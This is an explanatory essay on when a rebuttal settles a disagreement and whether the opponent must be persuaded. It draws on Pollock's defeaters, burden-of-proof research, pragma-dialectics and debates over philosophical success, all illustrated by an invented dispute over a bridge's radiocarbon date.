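# When a rebuttal settles a disagreement, and whether the opponent must be persuaded

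## What a rebuttal is and what it can settle

A rebuttal is an argument against another person's claim, or against their argument for it. Scientists and other experts rely on rebuttals to find errors in each other's work, but they often disagree about whether a rebuttal has succeeded, especially when the person being rebutted does not concede. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of argumentation (the study of how people reason with one another) have developed terms for such cases, which a small invented dispute can introduce.

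Lund, an archaeologist, publishes an article arguing that a ruined timber bridge already stood in the year 900, because a laboratory radiocarbon-dated her sample from one of its oak piles to about 850. Croft, a specialist in ancient timber, replies in the same journal that radiocarbon gives the age of the growth rings in the sample. He points out that Lund's sample came from the heart of the trunk, where the rings of an old oak may be two centuries older than the bark, so the builders could have felled the tree in 1030. Croft regards the matter as closed. Lund answers that the bridge did stand in 900, and repeats the date in her next book.

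Lund's claim is that the bridge already stood in 900, and both she and Croft accept that wording. If Croft attacked the statement that the bridge dates from exactly 850, he would be attacking something she never said. Her argument combines the radiocarbon date with an inference from the age of the wood to the age of the bridge. Croft's reply is a rebuttal whether or not he is right. Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, reserves "refutation" for a rebuttal that succeeds, which means the author has to give the argument up. He also says that merely asking a question is not usually a rebuttal, and that a procedural objection is not one either. A lawyer's complaint that the police obtained a piece of evidence illegally, for example, is not a rebuttal, because the evidence itself may still be convincing.

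### Attacking the argument and attacking the claim

Lund's premises could be true and her conclusion false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such reasoning defeasible, meaning that it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so further information may overturn it. Most reasoning about matters of fact is defeasible. The philosopher John Pollock, in his own *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls such information a defeater. He distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which attack the conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which attack the inference.

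His example concerns swans. Someone has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. Ornithologists make mistakes, but Herbert's word is still a reason to think her conclusion false, and so it is a rebutting objection. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has said nothing about swans. He has given her a reason to stop relying on Herbert, which is an undercutting objection, and Herbert may be right by accident. (He is: Australia has black swans.)

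Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, draws the distinction more precisely. If P is a reason for believing Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason for doubting that P would be true only if Q were true. For example, if a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the wall undercuts this reason, because the wall would look red in that light whatever its colour. But the lamp is not evidence that the wall is white.

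Croft's point about the heart of the trunk works like the red lamp. It gives a reason to doubt that wood dating to 850 shows the bridge stood in 900, but it leaves the age of the bridge open. For a rebutting objection, he would need evidence that the bridge was not standing in 900, such as a coin minted in 950 lying under the foot of a pile, in ground undisturbed since the pile went in. The names are a little awkward, since a rebuttal may consist of either kind of objection but only one kind is called "rebutting".

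An objection can also attack a premise, for example by claiming that the laboratory mixed up two samples. Pollock's undercutting defeater, strictly defined, attacks only the step from premises to conclusion, and *Pollock’s Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that his scheme omits some important ways of attacking an argument. For deciding what a rebuttal has settled, an attack on a premise belongs with the undercutting objections, because it removes the support for the claim without giving a reason to think the claim false.

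So Croft can be right about the sample while Lund is right about the bridge. Suppose that a diver later finds a pile with its bark still on, and that its outermost ring grew in 884. The new pile vindicates the claim but doesn't make the old argument any better. People sometimes reject an argument and keep its conclusion. ICAR's *Refutation*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation from a French research laboratory, gives the example of a speaker who expects Peter on Tuesday because Tuesday is Paul's birthday. A friend replies that the birthday is on Monday but that Peter is indeed coming on Tuesday, which the friend knows from having bought the tickets. The entry adds that in ideological debates only the most ascetic arguers refute bad arguments for conclusions they like.

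An undercutting objection can still weaken a claim. On Pollock's account, a conclusion survives if at least one undefeated argument supports it. If the radiocarbon date was Lund's only evidence, her claim is now only as plausible as it was before she took the sample, which may not be very plausible. To say more than that, a critic has to examine her other arguments too, or bring evidence of his own.

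The kind of objection also determines what would count as an answer. When two arguments rebut each other, each is a reason to reject the other's conclusion. The coin counts against the conclusion Lund drew from the date, and the date, if it is sound, counts against what Croft infers from the coin. Pollock holds that one should withhold belief when two such arguments are equally good, as when one friend reports rain and another, just as reliable, reports sunshine. Undercutting works in only one direction, so Lund cannot answer the point about the heart of the trunk by repeating the date. She has to challenge the point itself, for instance with a field notebook showing that she cut the sample just under the bark. If the notebook is sound, Croft's objection fails and her original argument stands again. A rebuttal that looks decisive can therefore fail when new evidence appears, even if no one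 reasoned badly.

Philosophers still disagree about how undercutting defeaters work. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater works only when combined with a further belief about what one's original belief rests on. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects his argument. This disagreement matters little in a published dispute, because the author has usually stated in print what the claim rests on.

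### Who has to prove what

Lund made the claim, so she has the burden of proof, which means she must give adequate reasons for it or lose the point. Whether Croft also has a burden depends on what he asserts. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), a conference paper on how ordinary people apply the rule, distinguishes disputes in which one party takes a position and the other only doubts it from disputes in which the parties take opposite positions. The burden falls on the claimant alone in the first kind of dispute and on both parties in the second.

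Van Laar and Krabbe (2011), in *The burden of criticism*, describe several replies that a critic such as Croft might make. He can ask why anyone should think that the bridge stood in 900 (a pure challenge). He can ask whether Lund has considered that the sample may come from the heart of the tree (a bound challenge, which names a ground for doubt). He can say that he does not expect her to make her case (a weak denial). None of these obliges him to prove anything about the age of the bridge. But if he says that the bridge did not stand in 900 (a strong denial), he has to support that claim. His point about the sample does not support it, because a pile from an old oak fits a bridge of 890 as well as it fits a bridge of 1030. The point can show only that Lund's reasons leave the question open, which is enough for someone who doubts her claim but not for someone who asserts the opposite.

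Critics often argue for the weaker position while asserting the stronger. Croft's "closed" is an example, because he has good grounds for saying that Lund has not shown the bridge to be so old, but so far none for saying that it is younger.

However, Van Laar and Krabbe propose that a doubter who has reasons for doubt should disclose them, so that the other side knows what it must answer. In their example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus, and Wilma asks whether he is sure. Bruce may fairly ask why she doubts it. He must still give her an argument, but he could learn from her answer which argument to give. By the same standard, Croft should not keep asking "are you sure?" without sharing what he knows about oak trees.

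The claimant can try to avoid defending her claim. Lund might tell Croft to prove that the bridge is later, even though Croft has only expressed doubt. She might write that the date "goes without saying", or offer her personal assurance instead of reasons. Non-specialists seem to recognise some of these moves as unreasonable. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* reports an experiment in which 70 Dutch school students aged 17 and 18, none with special schooling in argumentation theory, rated the last speaker's move in 32 short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). They judged it unreasonable to refuse to defend one's own position, whatever the subject, though they were more lenient when common opinion or the existing state of affairs favoured the speaker. They saw nothing wrong when a man whose partner accused him of cheating told her to prove it. The sample is small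 and limited to teenagers from one country, but the result suggests that theorists did not simply invent the rule that claimants must defend their claims.

When both parties have a position to defend, they may still disagree about who must go first. *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) distinguishes the duty to defend a position from the duty to defend it first, and assigns the second duty to whoever departs from what both parties had accepted. If Lund and Croft had both accepted that the bridge was built in the eleventh century, and Lund then disputed it, Lund would have to go first.

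The consequences of failing to prove a claim depend on the setting. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore described the burden as a "risk of nonpersuasion". *Burdens of persuasion and proof in everyday argumentation* (2010) explains that, in his view, the party with the burden loses by doing nothing, but an opponent who also does nothing still takes some risk, because he cannot tell how weak an argument might be enough. Criminal courts fix the risk in advance by placing the burden on the prosecutor and giving the accused the benefit of every reasonable doubt, a rule that *Burden Of Proof* (1998) ties to the presumption of innocence. A court has to reach a verdict, but archaeologists can leave a question open. If Lund cannot prove her claim and Croft cannot prove the opposite, the correct conclusion may be that nobody knows how old the bridge is.

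### Four meanings of "settled"

A person who calls a dispute settled may mean that the opponent has conceded, that a fair and neutral listener would be moved, that the experts have stopped disputing, or that the evidence is sufficient, whether or not anyone accepts it. ICAR's dictionary records part of this ambiguity in the word "refuted". In science, a proposition is refuted when someone shows it to be false, while in ordinary conversation, a line of argument counts as refuted once the speakers have discussed and dropped it. The narrow dispute over whether Lund's date supports her claim could end in different ways, which show how far these meanings can diverge.

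In one ending, Croft has offered only his impression of a photograph, but he is the senior figure and sits on the committee that funds Lund, so she gives in and writes that his objection succeeds. This is a concession, a party's open statement that an objection succeeds in whole or in part. If she also publishes a correction withdrawing or narrowing the claim, that correction is a public revision. Yet her notebook, which she has not reopened, shows that she cut the sample under the bark. A neutral listener would find Croft's case weak, and other archaeologists go on arguing about the bridge.

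Or suppose Croft reads out a laboratory report that places the sample at the centre of the trunk, but the laboratory has attached the report to the wrong sample. Anyone attentive and without a stake in the matter would side with him, including the fully rational listener whom the philosopher Peter van Inwagen calls an ideal agnostic. Lund remembers where she cut, so she concedes nothing, and her colleagues from the excavation keep up the dispute. The evidence would support her if it were labelled correctly.

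The dispute may also end with the question unresolved. Suppose a reservoir covers the site, funding goes to other work, and Croft's view survives in the standard handbook because Croft wrote the chapter. This is closure, the end of a dispute within a research community for whatever reason. Lund has retired and conceded nothing. Nobody established which part of the trunk the sample came from, and a neutral listener who went through the exchange would find no reason to prefer either side.

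Finally, suppose a museum technician examines the sample and finds the very centre of the tree in it. That is enough to show that the date cannot support Lund's conclusion, but it persuades no one, because the technician files the result in an appendix that neither Lund nor Croft reads. Lund does not concede, the specialists keep arguing, and a listener who hears only Lund and Croft has no reason to change their mind.

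Only this last meaning bears directly on whether Croft is right. But nobody can look up whether the evidence is sufficient the way they can look up a concession or read the current handbooks, so people use the other three as signs that it is.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Evidence that does not settle a question can still make a claim much more or less probable, and odds are a convenient way to keep track of the change. Odds of 4 to 1 on a claim mean that it is four times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 80 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. Suppose a neutral reader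 puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the bridge stood in 900, then learns that a coin of 950 was found under one of the piles. The chance of such a find is perhaps 1 in 100 if the claim is true, since a later repair crew might have replaced a pile, and 8 in 100 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/8, the new odds are 1 to 2, and the probability drops from 80 to about 33 per cent. Croft's undercutting objection moves the likelihood ratio of Lund's radiocarbon date towards 1, so the date counts for less, but the objection does not make the claim less probable than it was before Lund took the sample.

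## Whose agreement a successful rebuttal needs

Suppose Croft has made his point about the heart of the trunk as well as anyone could, and Lund still disagrees. Whether her disagreement counts against his rebuttal depends on whose agreement a successful rebuttal needs. Philosophers and argumentation scholars have variously proposed the opponent, every reasonable person who does not yet accept the conclusion, an imagined neutral audience, and nobody. Several of them developed their views by considering arguments about the existence of God, a subject on which opponents rarely concede, but the same standards apply to rebuttals because they are arguments too.

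### The opponent

The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began developing pragma-dialectics around 1980. It is a theory of argument as a way for two parties to resolve a difference of opinion. Its central model is an ideal discussion with four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties find out that they disagree, as when Lund says that the bridge stood in 900 and Croft doubts it. In the opening stage, they agree on who will defend what, and on which facts and rules to take for granted. Lund and Croft might agree that the laboratory is reliable and that an oak adds one ring a year. In the argumentation stage, Lund defends her claim against Croft's doubts and objections. In the concluding stage, they evaluate how far they have resolved their difference and in whose favour, according to the encyclopaedia article *Pragma dialectic*. The theory also has ten rules, and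 its founders call any breach of them a fallacy because it hinders a reasonable resolution.

The concluding rule requires a party to retract a claim it has failed to defend, and requires the other party to retract its doubt if the defence was conclusive. If Lund cannot answer the point about the trunk and has no other evidence, she must withdraw her claim, though she need not accept that the bridge is later. If she repeats the claim anyway, she has broken the rule, but this does not weaken Croft's rebuttal.

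So in pragma-dialectics, a rebuttal can succeed even if the opponent never gives in. The opponent's agreement matters earlier, in the choice of starting points. In *The Concluding Stage*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009) write that a successful attack or defence always proceeds *ex concessis*, from what the other side has conceded. They compare this with the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers agree to accept certain basic statements as true for the time being so that they can test theories against them. If Croft uses only premises Lund has accepted, she cannot complain that he assumed what he had to prove. She must either accept the result or take back something she said earlier.

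However, this also gives Lund some control over the result. She might never have agreed that the inner rings of an old oak can be two centuries older than the bark, and she might sincerely doubt it. Popa (2024) discusses Krabbe's question of whether, under the theory, a speaker may use only arguments that the other speaker has accepted in advance. If so, Lund can block a good objection by rejecting its premises at the start. If not, the theory needs another way to determine which premises Croft may use.

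Agreed premises can also be false. Lumer (2006), in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, calls pragma-dialectics "consensualistic" because it makes removing a difference of opinion the aim of argument, and he examines what it offers someone who wants true or justified beliefs. *Logic In The Pragma-Dialectical Theory* (2010) quotes a passage in which van Eemeren and Grootendorst require that the premises be acceptable and that the inference pass their acceptability on to the conclusion. But if Lund and Croft both accept a laboratory report on the wrong sample, they can follow every rule and still end with Lund retracting a claim that her real evidence supports.

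The parties also have to apply the concluding rule themselves. They may disagree about whether Lund's defence has failed, just as they did about the bridge, and then somebody else has to judge. Van Eemeren and Andone allow for this when they write that two parties with opposing views may be trying to convince each other or a neutral audience.

### Every reasonable person who does not yet agree

In *Arguing about Gods*, Oppy proposes a much stricter standard for claims that have long been controversial. A successful argument for such a claim should persuade everyone who does not yet accept it. Craig (2008) points out in *Arguing Successfully about God* that Oppy later limits this to people who are reasonable and hold reasonable views on the subject. So if someone remains unpersuaded, either that person is being unreasonable or the argument has failed.

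Oppy admits that his standard for a successful argument is very high. He prefers it to any standard that would require people to call some arguments successful even though they don't accept the conclusions. His standard is hard to meet because reasonable people can disagree for many reasons. Some have blind spots, but Oppy thinks that even perfectly rational people could disagree. They may have different evidence, or they may have met the same evidence in a different order and been unable to keep all of it in mind at once. They may also have started from different prior probabilities (their estimates before seeing the evidence), and he sees no reason to think that only one set is reasonable. Lund and Croft have different evidence, because she cut the sample herself and he has only read about it.

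Oppy adds that a claim should be judged on all the relevant evidence available, and that it is not interesting to show that the claim is probable given a carefully selected part of that evidence. If Croft found a coin from 950 under one of the piles, he would still have to weigh it with everything else known about the bridge.

Craig, a Christian philosopher who defends arguments of the kind that Oppy rejects, replies that Oppy gives no argument for this standard and that it defeats itself. People have long disagreed about what makes an argument successful. A case for Oppy's standard would therefore meet that standard only if it ought to persuade every reasonable person who now rejects the standard, and Oppy offers no such case. This is a fair point against anyone who insists that the standard is the only correct one, but Oppy could still use it to pick out an especially strong kind of success.

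Craig's other objections are stronger. Suppose A offers B a sound argument from premises that B rationally accepts, and B changes her mind. The argument may still fail by Oppy's standard, because some other reasonable person could reject one of the premises. The standard also makes objecting too easy, since a critic can fault almost any argument by showing that a reasonable person could reject a premise. Craig complains that many of Oppy's objections look like mere quibbles. For example, one argument for God's existence relies on the principle that everything that begins to exist has a cause. Oppy wants eight classes of questions about the nature of causation answered before he will assess such arguments.

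A knockdown argument is one that nobody could reasonably resist. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne 2013) collects several remarks on them by the philosopher David Lewis. In 1983 Lewis warned that he had none to offer, because philosophical theories are never refuted conclusively, though he added that Gödel and Gettier might have done so. (Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent and workable set of axioms can settle every question in arithmetic, and Edmund Gettier gave counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.) In 1993 he wrote that philosophical debate almost always ends in deadlock. Yet in a posthumous paper he judged that even the most ambitious version of the argument from evil, which infers from the evil in the world that there is no God, succeeds conclusively unless one sets the standards for success unreasonably high. Ballantyne considers two explanations,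 that Lewis may have changed his mind or that he may have come to think it unreasonable to require a knockdown argument.

Ballantyne then defines a knockdown argument as one that anyone who understands it, and has no reason to doubt that they do, would be *strongly* irrational to reject. He doesn't define it as one that all experts accept, because biased experts might accept a bad argument and some experts might never have heard of a good one. He adds the condition about doubt because of cases like the one he imagines for Claire, who understands such an argument perfectly but has good reason to believe, wrongly, that she has just swallowed a hallucinogenic cactus. It is rational for her to hold back. He includes "strongly" because it is slightly irrational to reject even a feeble argument for no reason.

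An argument of this kind ought to produce agreement, and if biased listeners reject it, Ballantyne blames them. Its conclusion may still be false. He suggests that before Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, physicists had knockdown arguments for the existence of the luminiferous ether, the medium they believed carried light.

### Ideal agnostics

Van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, thinks it is too much to ask that an argument convince every rational person, or even one determined opponent. He instead imagines a debate between two characters, Atheist and Theist, in front of a hall full of agnostics. Atheist is trying to turn the agnostics into atheists. Theist, at this stage, is trying only to convince them that Atheist's arguments should not do so. Everyone in the hall is highly intelligent, well informed and tireless. The agnostics badly want to know whether there is a God, do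 not care which answer is right, and will stay agnostic if they can't find an answer they have good reason to believe. Neither debater is interested in changing the other's mind, and each asks only whether the agnostics will accept a premise.

Atheist presents the argument from evil. If God existed, he would be morally perfect, and so would want there to be no evil, and all-powerful, and so could prevent it. But there is evil, so there is no God. Theist answers that people often have reasons for not doing what they want to do and could do. For example, Alice's mother is dying in great pain. Alice longs for her to die today and, as a doctor or nurse, could easily arrange it, but she may think it wrong or fear a murder charge. God might also have reasons for allowing evil.

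Van Inwagen does not think this is enough, because Atheist could still make a good case that an all-powerful being would never need suffering as a means to anything. Theist must also tell a story in which God has a good reason for allowing evil. He does not have to claim that the story is true, only that it is a real possibility if God exists. Van Inwagen compares him to someone defending Clarissa, a single mother who left her two small children alone late one night. The defender suggests that one of them fell ill and that Clarissa, who has no telephone, went out for help. He doesn't know that this happened, but it may well have. A lawyer who told a jury that his client might have an identical twin of whom all record had been lost would not raise a real doubt, because that possibility is too remote. If the agnostics think Theist's story may well be true, then for all they know one of Atheist's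 premises is false, and they remain agnostics.

At that point Theist has done what he set out to do, although he has converted nobody. *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (Hu, 2017) quotes a book in which van Inwagen turns the debate into a definition. An argument for a claim succeeds if, under ideal circumstances, someone could use it to convert an audience of ideal agnostics to that claim while an ideal opponent did his best to prevent it. By this definition, the critic's task is easier than the claimant's. Croft's rebuttal of Lund's argument succeeds if Lund cannot convert listeners who have heard the rebuttal. But if Croft asserts that the bridge did not stand in 900, he takes over Atheist's role and has to convert the listeners himself.

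The ideal agnostics come from our time and culture, and they share its widely accepted beliefs, some of which may be wrong. A successful argument, like a knockdown argument, can therefore have a false conclusion. Van Inwagen accepts that an argument might have convinced an eighteenth-century audience that space is infinite and yet fail with an audience today.

Alexander, in *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success*, objects that the definition makes a critic's task far too easy. Theist could end the debate within seconds by presenting the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God. That argument would not persuade an audience of agnostics, but nobody knows that it is unsound, and if it is sound, the argument from evil must have a false premise.

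This trick works if a critic need only mention something nobody has shown to be false, but it is much less convincing if he has to raise a real possibility. The agnostics already thought that God might exist, so they learn little from hearing that a proof of his existence might be sound. Similarly, Croft could not defeat Lund by saying that the laboratory's equipment might have failed on the day, unless he had some reason to suspect it did. But van Inwagen needs a firm line between real and remote possibilities, and he draws it mainly by example.

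Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, think van Inwagen's definition of a successful argument is wrong. As Hu reports one of their objections, an argument that proceeds by obviously valid reasoning from generally known premises to an important conclusion would be a perfect example of success. But ideally rational people who knew the premises would already have drawn the conclusion, so the argument would have no ideal agnostics to convert and could not succeed by van Inwagen's definition.

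Hu replies that people can know two things without putting them together. Someone may know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants, and that people send flowers to graves, without ever having thought that people send reproductive structures to graves. An argument can therefore convert even perfectly logical agnostics by connecting premises they already accept. Kelly and McGrath might answer that agnostics with unlimited patience would have worked through all the combinations beforehand, so Hu suggests giving them unlimited time and patience only once the debate begins. This saves the definition, but it makes the agnostics less ideal, and the success of some arguments now depends on how much thinking they did before the debate. The problem hardly arises in a dispute like Lund and Croft's, where a critic usually brings facts that the listeners did not have, such as the position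 of the sample in the trunk.

Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, keeps the neutral audience but finds two gaps in the definition. First, van Inwagen does not specify how much evidence the agnostics require. He often compares them to a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, but a jury decides whether to hold someone criminally liable, whereas the agnostics decide only what to believe. Hanna describes two weaker legal standards, which require a claim to be either more likely true than not or substantially more likely true than not. Second, van Inwagen assumes that all ideal agnostics would react alike. Hanna doubts this, because competent and unbiased people can have different intuitions about a premise.

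Hanna proposes instead that an argument succeeds if enough of the audience would conclude that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. By "appropriate" he means the weakest standard that would let the argument give people knowledge of its conclusion, if the conclusion is true. He rejects requiring unanimity or a very large majority, but doesn't otherwise say how many people are enough. He also doesn't settle which standard is appropriate, though he leans towards weaker ones, partly because an argument for a very strict standard would probably fail to meet it. Craig raises the same objection to Oppy.

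Whether a rebuttal has succeeded can depend on the standard chosen. Suppose a listener thinks the bridge is as likely as not to have stood in 900, then learns of the coin of 950, which has a likelihood ratio of 1/8. The odds on Lund's claim fall from 1:1 to 1:8, so the listener now thinks the claim is about 89 per cent likely to be false. Croft has shown that the bridge is more likely than not to be later than 900, and arguably that this is substantially more likely, but he has not shown beyond reasonable doubt that it is later.

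Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, suggest a still weaker standard. They find it puzzling that van Inwagen rejects stricter standards on the ground that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could meet them, when he believes that no such argument meets his own standard either. On their model, an argument succeeds if it makes a neutral listener more inclined to accept its conclusion, perhaps by some minimum amount, even if the listener remains agnostic. Success then comes in degrees, which a likelihood ratio can express. They acknowledge that the model has a weakness when a claim is very probable to begin with, because a neutral listener starts well below that probability and even a poor argument might move them much of the way towards it. They suggest that it may be better to imagine a listener whose initial inclination already matches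 the claim's probability.

Nobody can assemble an audience of ideal agnostics, so van Inwagen, as Hu explains, substitutes long examination by informed and rational people. He reasons that if an argument for a philosophical claim could convert ideal agnostics, that claim would probably be more widely agreed on by now than any such claim actually is. Kelly and McGrath deny that disagreement among actual philosophers is good evidence that an argument has failed. Hanna imagines a claim that 70 per cent of philosophers accept, all of them knowing the arguments, and doubts that the dissent of the other 30 per cent shows that the arguments have failed.

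The numbers also depend on which philosophers are asked. Hanna cites a 2009 survey in which 72.8 per cent of philosophers in the main group accepted or leaned towards atheism, while 72.3 per cent of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. Specialists tend to know the arguments better, but believers may be more likely to specialise in the field. Real audiences and communities of experts are therefore imperfect stand-ins for ideal agnostics.

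### Nobody

On one view, a rebuttal succeeds if its premises are true and give its conclusion enough support, regardless of who agrees. This view is most attractive in mathematics. Hu finds it counter-intuitive that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem should succeed when mathematicians hear it but fail when politicians do.

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why even a perfect argument cannot guarantee assent. The Tortoise has Achilles write down two premises from a proof by Euclid: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It follows that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this and has Achilles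 write it down as a third premise, but he still does not accept the conclusion, because he has not yet granted that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles adds that as a fourth premise, and the same exchange repeats. Some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps.

Philosophers usually take the lesson to be that a person has to draw the conclusion themselves, and that adding another premise cannot replace that step. Lund could accept that her sample came from the centre of the trunk, and that such wood cannot show when the builders felled the tree, and still decline to conclude that her date fails to support her claim. If Croft responded by offering her another premise, he would be repeating Achilles's mistake.

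Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, argues more generally in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that for any argument, some possible mind would reject it. A mind that accepts an argument is a physical system that responds to it in a certain way, and one could in principle build a very similar system that responds in the opposite way. He pictures a mind in which a transistor signals assent, and a near copy in which a little grey man hidden under the transistor climbs out and reverses the signal. His argument rules out any standard that requires every possible mind to agree, though it doesn't show how often actual people reject good arguments.

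The standards above do not require that. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, like Oppy, ask what people ought to accept, and van Inwagen asks what ideally rational people would accept. The Tortoise would break the concluding rule, and he would not qualify as an ideal agnostic. But once a standard is ideal in this way, it is no longer obvious what the agreement adds. If the ideal agnostics side with Croft, they do so because his evidence is good, so their agreement is not what makes it good.

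In *Individualised Philosophical Success*, Cailes also separates success from public agreement. Many philosophers reasonably think they have successful arguments on the big questions, yet philosophers as a group have not converged on answers. These facts conflict only if philosophers publicly recognise successful arguments as successful, and Cailes rejects that assumption. On this account, an argument's success depends on whether an individual is justified in believing it, so a philosopher can have a successful argument that most colleagues do not recognise as successful.

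If a rebuttal can succeed without anyone's agreement, Lund and Croft will each say that the evidence is on their side. Hanna thinks it is too simple to say that good arguments are those that are sound or otherwise strong, because it is not always obvious which arguments are sound, and people still have to decide how strong is strong enough. In the ending where Croft relies on a laboratory report that belongs to a different sample, his rebuttal fails because its premise is false, but only Lund is in a position to suspect this.

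### Whether the opponent should have a veto

That case is the best reason to care whether the opponent agrees. An author often knows her own evidence better than anyone else and is the most likely to notice that a critic has misread her. Lund, for example, remembers where she cut the sample. If Croft had attacked the statement that the bridge dates from exactly 850, a neutral audience that had not read Lund's article might have thought he had won. Needing her agreement would have made him find out what she had actually claimed and look for premises she accepts, rather than assume the point at issue.

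On the other hand, if a rebuttal needs the opponent's agreement, an opponent can defeat it by refusing to reconsider. Fischer and Tognazzini describe a reply they often meet in debates about whether people can be morally responsible if earlier causes determine everything. Someone offers a consideration for one side and is told that the other side "would reject that", as though an argument could use only what a person with an "iron-clad commitment" to the opposite view would grant. They think philosophers could make no progress on contested questions under such a requirement. It would also give Lund a reason not to reconsider, since her claim becomes safer the less willing she is to do so. Nor would her agreement always show that an objection was good. In another of the endings, she concedes to a weak one because Croft sits on the committee that funds her.

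One might try to give a veto only to opponents who deserve it. Van Inwagen does something like this in two passages that Ballantyne quotes. He once believed that an argument for Church's thesis, a claim about which functions a mechanical procedure can compute, was strong enough to convince any rational person. Then he learned that the eminent mathematician László Kalmár doubted the thesis. He was unwilling to suppose that Kalmár was mad or irrational, so he changed his mind about the argument. But he gives no such weight to the Flat Earth Society. Although some of its members are very clever and know all about the photographs from space, he calls them "intellectually perverse".

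Most people would agree with him in both cases. But he can dismiss the flat-earthers only because he is already certain the earth is round, so he is not using their agreement to test whether the evidence is good enough. He was less certain about Church's thesis, so Kalmár's doubt could teach him something. A rule that gives reasonable opponents a veto therefore tends to be circular in the disputes where people most want such a rule. Croft thinks Lund is unreasonable because he thinks his rebuttal is decisive, and Lund thinks she is reasonable because she thinks it isn't.

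It seems better to give the opponent a chance to respond than to require their agreement. Croft should send Lund his objection before he calls the matter closed, let her correct any misreading, and ask which premise she rejects and why. If she produces her field notebook, he has to address what it contains. If she only repeats that the bridge is old, he has lost very little by asking, and other people can compare what both have said. Her continued refusal to agree may also count as evidence, though how much depends on her reasons.

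### Which standard to use

The right standard depends on what people want to do with the result. If Lund and Croft have to write a joint report on the bridge, each needs the other's agreement, and pragma-dialectics describes a fair way to reach it. The concluding rule also helps anyone who wants to criticise how the two have behaved. Under that rule, a scholar who repeats a claim after failing to defend it has done something wrong, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

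A museum curator writing a label for the bridge doesn't need either of them to concede. She can ask what well-informed people with no stake would conclude after hearing both sides, and she can choose a standard of evidence to fit the label. "Probably tenth-century" requires less evidence than an unqualified date. An official deciding whether a developer may clear the site should demand more than a likelihood that the bridge is recent, because clearing the site can't be undone.

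Oppy's standard, like Ballantyne's account of knockdown arguments, suits a critic who wants to say that anyone who still disagrees is being unreasonable. Croft comes close to saying this about Lund when he calls the matter closed. The technician's discovery of the tree's centre in the sample might justify that charge on the narrow question of whether Lund's date supports her claim, provided she had seen the result, but nothing Croft has offered would justify it on the age of the bridge.

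An archaeologist deciding whether to take more samples needs much less. She needs to know only whether Croft's objection has shifted the odds enough to make another test worthwhile, which is close to what Fischer and Tognazzini propose. For a reader who just wants to know whether the bridge stood in 900, agreement from Lund, Croft or a neutral audience is useful as far as it indicates what the evidence supports.

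## How to test a rebuttal against the argument it attacks

The museum curator can judge how Croft's objection affects Lund's claim without waiting for either to concede. She needs to know what Lund claimed, how Lund argued for it, which step Croft attacks, and how much support the claim has left afterwards. She should answer these questions in that order, because if she gets the claim wrong, she will also misjudge the objections to it.

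### The steps in order

The curator first quotes Lund's claim, including any qualifications she attached to it. Lund wrote that the bridge already stood in 900. If a newspaper has since reported that she found the oldest bridge in the country, an objection to that report doesn't rebut what she wrote.

Next, the curator restates the argument in a form that Lund would accept as her own. The laboratory dated the sample to about 850. The builders felled the tree within a few decades of that date and used the timber soon afterwards. So the bridge stood by 900. Lund may never have stated the premise about felling, but her conclusion doesn't follow without it. When an author leaves out such a premise, whoever restates the argument should supply the most plausible one that makes the conclusion follow. It would be unfair to say Lund assumes that the builders felled the tree in exactly 850, since her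 argument allows for a gap of almost fifty years.

The curator can then find the step that Croft attacks. *The Voice of the Other* (Slob, 2005) describes three questions that theorists of argument ask about a reason: whether it is acceptable, whether it is relevant to the conclusion, and whether it is adequate, meaning that the argument still holds after considering what might count against it. If Croft says that the laboratory mixed up two samples, he is questioning whether the date is acceptable. His point about the heart of the trunk questions its relevance, and if he pointed to a coin of 950 under one of the piles, he would be questioning its adequacy. An objection that raises none of these questions, such as Croft's remark that Lund has never excavated a bridge, probably doesn't attack the argument.

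An objection can be correct without changing the conclusion, so the curator now deletes the attacked step and checks whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose Croft shows that the laboratory understated its margin of error and that the wood could date from 870. Wood from 870 could still have gone into a bridge by 900. Or suppose that Lund also cites a land charter of 895 that mentions "the road to the bridge". Croft's point about the trunk then removes only one of her two reasons.

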